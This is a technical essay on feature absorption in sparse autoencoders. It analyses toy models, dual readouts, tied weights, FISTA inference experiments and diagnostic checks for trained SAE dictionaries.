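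Absorption can happen when a specific feature fires only together with a more general one. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* follows earlier work in which the same researchers found absorption in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma language models. One latent (a feature of the SAE, which may not match a true one) seemed to fire on words that start with S, but it stayed off for a few, such as "short". The researchers suspected that other latents had taken over the "starts with S" direction for those words. If a latent for deception missed cases in the same way, it would be harder to notice, because nobody has a list of the right answers.

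An experiment to reproduce the fault reused the four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did. Feature 1 still fired on 5% of inputs, and feature 0 fired without it on another 20%. Every feature fired with strength 1. Training used the usual penalty on the sum of the coefficients.

The true directions of features 0 and 1 are f₀ and f₁. The first latent's decoder vector matched f₀, but the second's was a mixture of f₀ and f₁. In the encoder, the second latent's readout still pointed along f₁, while the first's responded negatively to f₁, which turned that latent off whenever feature 1 was on.

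If the mixture is an equal one, the learned atoms are

d₀ = f₀,  d₁ = (f₀ + f₁)/√2

with an overlap of 0.71. The readouts that give 1 on their own atom and 0 on the other are

w₀ = f₀ − f₁,  w₁ = √2 f₁

For example, w₀ᵀd₁ = (1 − 1)/√2 = 0 and w₁ᵀd₁ = √2/√2 = 1. These duals have the same pattern as the learned encoder and predict the reported readings almost exactly.

| True features on | First latent, predicted | First latent, reported | Second latent, predicted | Second latent, reported |
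|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.42 |

The readings alone don't determine the encoder, because a ReLU would give the first latent the same values for any readout f₀ − tf₁ with t ≥ 1. But together with the pattern in the weights, they suggest that this encoder is very close to the exact dual of a wrong dictionary.

Each of these duals is 45° from its atom, a cosine of 0.71. The true features don't interfere, so an SAE that had found them would need no gap. Someone with only the trained weights would see two overlapping atoms and two readouts that cancel the cross-talk perfectly, which looks like the healthy behaviour Nanda inferred from his median of 0.5.

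### Why the training objective prefers the merged atom

The coefficients for f₀ + f₁ sum to 2 with the true atoms, but a single coefficient of 1.41 is enough with the merged atom. Averaged over all inputs, the sum for these two features falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every input exactly, so the absorbed one has the lower loss.

Training can gradually tilt the second atom from f₁ towards f₀ until that atom alone rebuilds f₀ + f₁. At a tilt of angle φ, rebuilding f₀ + f₁ takes a coefficient of 1/cos φ on the tilted atom and 1 − tan φ on f₀. For small φ in radians, these sum to about 2 − φ, so a small tilt already lowers the penalty. The sum keeps falling until φ reaches 45°, where the coefficient on f₀ reaches zero and the first latent switches off. The tilt would do harm only on inputs with feature 1 alone, which would need a negative coefficient on f₀, and the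 data contain no such inputs.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general condition behind this. Take two features i and j. Subtract the mean from feature j's coefficients and divide by the distance from the mean to the lowest value, so that −1 means "off". In an optimal dictionary, −dᵢᵀdⱼ must lie within the range of these rescaled values on the inputs where feature i is off. (The full condition treats all the other features jointly.)

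In the toy model, feature 1's rescaled values are −1 when it is off and 19 when it is on. Feature 1 never fires without feature 0, so only −1 occurs while feature 0 is off, and the overlap would have to be exactly 1 to pass. The true atoms have an overlap of 0, so they fail. They would pass if the two features fired independently, because both values would then occur while feature 0 was off, and any overlap between −1 and 1 would pass. The absorbed pair passes because its second latent fires only when the first is off, and the range from −1 to 19 includes −0.71.

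Dorrell's argument also covers a specific feature that has no latent of its own. If "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, an optimal "dog" atom must include some of the labrador direction. That single atom is then wrong, and there may be no second latent from which to detect the error.

The analysis assumes every input gets its best possible code, and it includes no encoder. Absorption can therefore occur without a weak encoder, and a stronger one wouldn't remove it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) instead links absorption to training getting stuck at partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't lower the loss. In the toy model, better optimisation would make absorption worse, because the absorbed dictionary has the lower loss, whereas it could solve the problem if getting stuck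 were the only cause. The two accounts use different losses (Tang and colleagues leave out the sparsity penalty), so both could be right about different SAEs.

Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. On the text the SAE was trained on, none of the 14 million pairs among 3,700 features violated it, but violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code. A violation is therefore a useful warning that an SAE is being applied to unsuitable data. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because it means only that the codes are consistent with an optimum of the SAE's own objective, and absorbed features are consistent with that too.

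### When the hierarchy is imperfect

Real features rarely follow such strict rules. In another run of *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, feature 1 fired without feature 0 in 5% of the cases where it fired. At a penalty coefficient of 0.005, absorption was slight, and the latent for feature 0 still had an activation of 0.61 when both features were on. At a coefficient of 0.02, its activation in that case was 0.

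The stronger penalty also made the encoder for feature 1's latent respond to feature 0 as well as feature 1, which the researchers couldn't explain. The reported readings account for it. This latent gave 0.70 for feature 1 alone and 1.40 for both features together, so its readout w must satisfy wᵀf₀ = 0.70. It gave 0 for feature 0 alone, so the bias must be −0.70 or lower, and wᵀf₁ must then be at least 1.40. With a bias of exactly −0.70, the readout is 18° from the merged atom and 27° from the dual √2 f₁.

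A latent that takes part in complete absorption can have an encoder closer to its atom than to its dual. The encoder's cosine with the atom would be 0.95, too high to look suspicious.

### What tying prevents and what it costs

Tying the weights removed absorption in the toy model because a tied readout along f₀ stays active when feature 1 appears. It gives 1 on both f₀ and f₀ + f₁. If the second atom were still the merged one, its reading on f₀ + f₁ would be 1.41, and the SAE would reconstruct that input as 2f₀ + f₁, counting f₀ twice. Moving the second atom to f₁ removes this error.

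The correct SAE is slightly less sparse than the absorbed one, with an average of 0.30 of these two latents active per input rather than 0.25. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers argued that this may be no loss, because a language model certainly represents properties such as "noun", which are on for much of the text, and an SAE that makes them look rare is distorting them. That seems right for absorption, but it doesn't mean that every gain in sparsity from untied weights comes from distortion. Costa and Tolooshams's tied SAEs came close to their untied ones with about as many active features, but they didn't measure absorption, and the post's researchers hadn't yet tried tying on a language model.

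Untied weights allow good readouts of a wrong dictionary, but tying the weights can also make the dictionary wrong when the true features overlap. A tied readout can't rotate away from a neighbouring atom while its own atom stays in place, so training may rotate the atoms away from each other, as in Costa and Tolooshams's gradient calculation. Two atoms with an overlap of 0.6 would each have to rotate by about 18° to become orthogonal. If 0.6 was the true overlap, the decoder would now be wrong, even though every encoder would still match its decoder perfectly.

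The encoder and decoder can match perfectly even when the errors are larger than this. Tang and colleagues show an example with four true features in which the reconstruction loss is close to zero, but neither the encoder nor the decoder directions line up with the features. A simple case of how this can happen uses two orthogonal unit vectors g₀ and g₁ in a plane, with g₀, −g₀, g₁ and −g₁ as both atoms and readouts, followed by a ReLU. For any x, one of the first pair reconstructs x's component along g₀ and one of the second pair reconstructs its component along g₁, so reconstruction is exact however we rotate the four vectors together. They also form a tight frame, so each atom is its own best readout, and the cosine is 1 for every latent. The cosine therefore can't distinguish between rotations, although a sparsity penalty would favour some over others.

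*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* suggests two compromises. One adds a loss term that keeps the encoder and decoder similar without making them equal. The other trains a tied SAE and then fine-tunes the encoder separately. The second would work in the toy model because, with the decoder fixed at f₀ and f₁, switching off the first latent on f₀ + f₁ would leave a squared error of 1, far more than the resulting reduction in the penalty. In a dictionary with real overlaps, the fine-tuning could also let the readouts move towards their duals, but it wouldn't undo any distortion of the atoms from the tied stage.

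### Is the encoder or the dictionary the limit?

If the atoms are wrong, better inference with the same atoms may not help. In the toy model it wouldn't, because the lowest-loss code for f₀ + f₁ still uses only the merged atom. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with random feature directions and ten active features. They trained SAEs, froze the decoders and replaced the encoders with FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA that optimises the code for each input. They scored the recovered codes by their average correlation with the true codes, after matching each latent to a true feature.

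The SAE encoders and FISTA with the SAEs' frozen decoders both scored about 0.15 to 0.4. Learning a new dictionary with FISTA throughout raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.95 on the smaller problems. FISTA with the true atoms was nearly perfect, so the inputs contained enough information. Tuning FISTA's sparsity penalty raised the frozen decoders' scores somewhat, for example from 0.25 to 0.4 with 5,000 features, but they stayed far below the score with the true atoms.

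TopK was an exception. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 using those atoms, while the SAE's own encoder scored only about 0.35 to 0.45. At 5,000 features, neither the SAEs nor the separate dictionary learning found the right directions.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) repeated the replacement with dictionaries of very different quality. Their synthetic activations had 768 dimensions and about 60 active features. The table shows results for features that were all equally likely to fire. The last two columns use the same kind of correlation score.

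| SAE | Atoms | Cosine between learned and true atoms | Score with the SAE's encoder | Score with FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Most of the remaining error came from the encoder when the atoms were nearly right, but changing the encoder made almost no difference when they were badly wrong. So Barin-Pacela and colleagues' conclusion that the dictionary is the bottleneck holds for dictionaries as poor as most of theirs, but not for every SAE. Even the large gains in the table don't show that the encoder's directions were bad. Part of the gain would remain with the best possible directions, because FISTA takes many steps and no single readout per feature can match it exactly.

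Both experiments changed the inference after training, when the atoms could no longer adapt, whereas Vafaii and colleagues changed it during training. Their model, BeFOND, has no encoder. Instead, it repeatedly updates the code for each input, and active features with positively overlapping atoms suppress one another. When they removed all interactions between features, the model recovered the true directions less well as overlap increased. Restoring the suppressing interactions substantially improved recovery. With only the excitatory interactions, nearly every feature in the dictionary became active and recovery was worse.

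Poor inference during training can therefore produce a poor dictionary, even if replacing the encoder afterwards doesn't help. Choi and colleagues have similar evidence. Their method, which uses FISTA throughout training, recovered nearly all atoms and codes in 16 synthetic settings. It also re-estimates the coefficients without the penalty and discourages similar atoms from firing together, so better inference may not fully explain the result.

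For a feature on its own, the average gradient for its atom is proportional to how often the feature fires. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, with fixed codes and ordinary gradient descent, the ratio of the slowest to the fastest learning time in the dictionary is at least the ratio of the highest to the lowest firing rate. Rates of one in ten and one in 10,000 would give a factor of at least 1,000. In their ablations, rescaling the updates to remove this imbalance, together with a similar change to inference, gave better recovery in fewer updates. Rare features in an SAE may therefore have bad atoms because their training is unfinished, and a gap between encoder and decoder could shrink with more training.

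### Checks on a trained SAE

Nobody knows the true atoms of a language model, so we can't compute the cosine with them. The theory still allows several checks that need only the SAE and a sample of activations. The absorbed toy SAE is a good test of each check because we know it is faulty.

The studies of drift and cross-talk don't compare the learned encoder with the dual, the least-interference readout for each feature. This readout can be calculated from the decoder's atoms, the covariance of the codes estimated on a sample, and the covariance of the reconstruction error, which is used as the noise. The calculation for each feature leaves out that feature's own term. The test is whether the learned encoder direction is closer to this readout than to the feature's atom.

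The absorbed SAE would pass this check. Its two merged directions are linearly independent, so without noise the computed readouts are f₀ − f₁ and √2 f₁ regardless of the firing rates. The check is also partly circular, because the code statistics come from the encoder being checked. In those statistics, the first latent would fire on 20% of inputs, although feature 0 is on for 25%.

Another check, which needs no codes, is to multiply each encoder direction by the covariance of the activations. This should recover the atom if features are uncorrelated. For the absorbed SAE, which is faulty, the results lie only 4° and 7° from the learned atoms. An SAE with the correct atoms and matching readouts would do worse on this check, at 11° and 38°, because the true features are correlated.

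Costa and Tolooshams inspected encoder cross-talk and found it near zero for pairs of features that often fire strongly together. Absorbed pairs are missing from such a sample because they never fire together. Adding pairs with high decoder overlap and no co-firing would include them, but it would also include pairs that really are exclusive. The base64 features of Bricken and colleagues show how hard it is to tell the two kinds of pair apart. These features were the earlier example of encoders spreading apart to avoid cross-talk. Dorrell uses them as an example of splitting, a close relative of absorption in which the sparse objective breaks a general feature into exclusive parts, and both descriptions may be correct.

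The next step would be to put the computed readouts into the SAE, refit the biases or thresholds, and measure reconstruction error, sparsity and which latents fire. The closest experiments so far replace the encoder with FISTA, but that changes the whole inference method. If the computed readouts did as well as the learned ones, any further tilt in the encoder would be unnecessary for reconstruction. If they did worse, the learned encoder might be using its threshold in a way that the linear formula leaves out. In the absorbed toy SAE, the substitution would leave the error at zero.

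Low error also doesn't show that the code is the only sparse one that fits. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that it is poorly understood whether SAE dictionaries guarantee a unique sparse code.

All of these checks can miss absorption because no test on the activations alone can distinguish it from a case where the absorbed dictionary is correct. Suppose the true features were f₀ at strength 1 and (f₀ + f₁)/√2 at strength 1.41, and they never fired together. With the right firing rates, they would produce exactly the same activations as the original hierarchy, but the absorbed dictionary would be the correct one.

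Varying a feature's strength can help show whether two features are truly exclusive. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* varied the strength of feature 0 and found that its latent gave weak readings when feature 1 was also present. These readings fell from 0.20 to 0.10 to 0 as feature 0's strength fell from 1 to 0.9 to 0.75. There is no reason to expect this pattern from two truly exclusive features.

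The other way to tell a fault from ordinary cross-talk is to use labels. A commenter on the post proposed comparing the inputs that score highest along a latent's encoder direction with those that score highest along its decoder direction. If an input scores high along the decoder direction but the latent stays off, it may be a case of absorption. Ordinary cross-talk from an overlapping atom also produces this pattern, so someone has to check whether the feature is present in the input. For a "starts with S" feature, the word's spelling is enough to check this.
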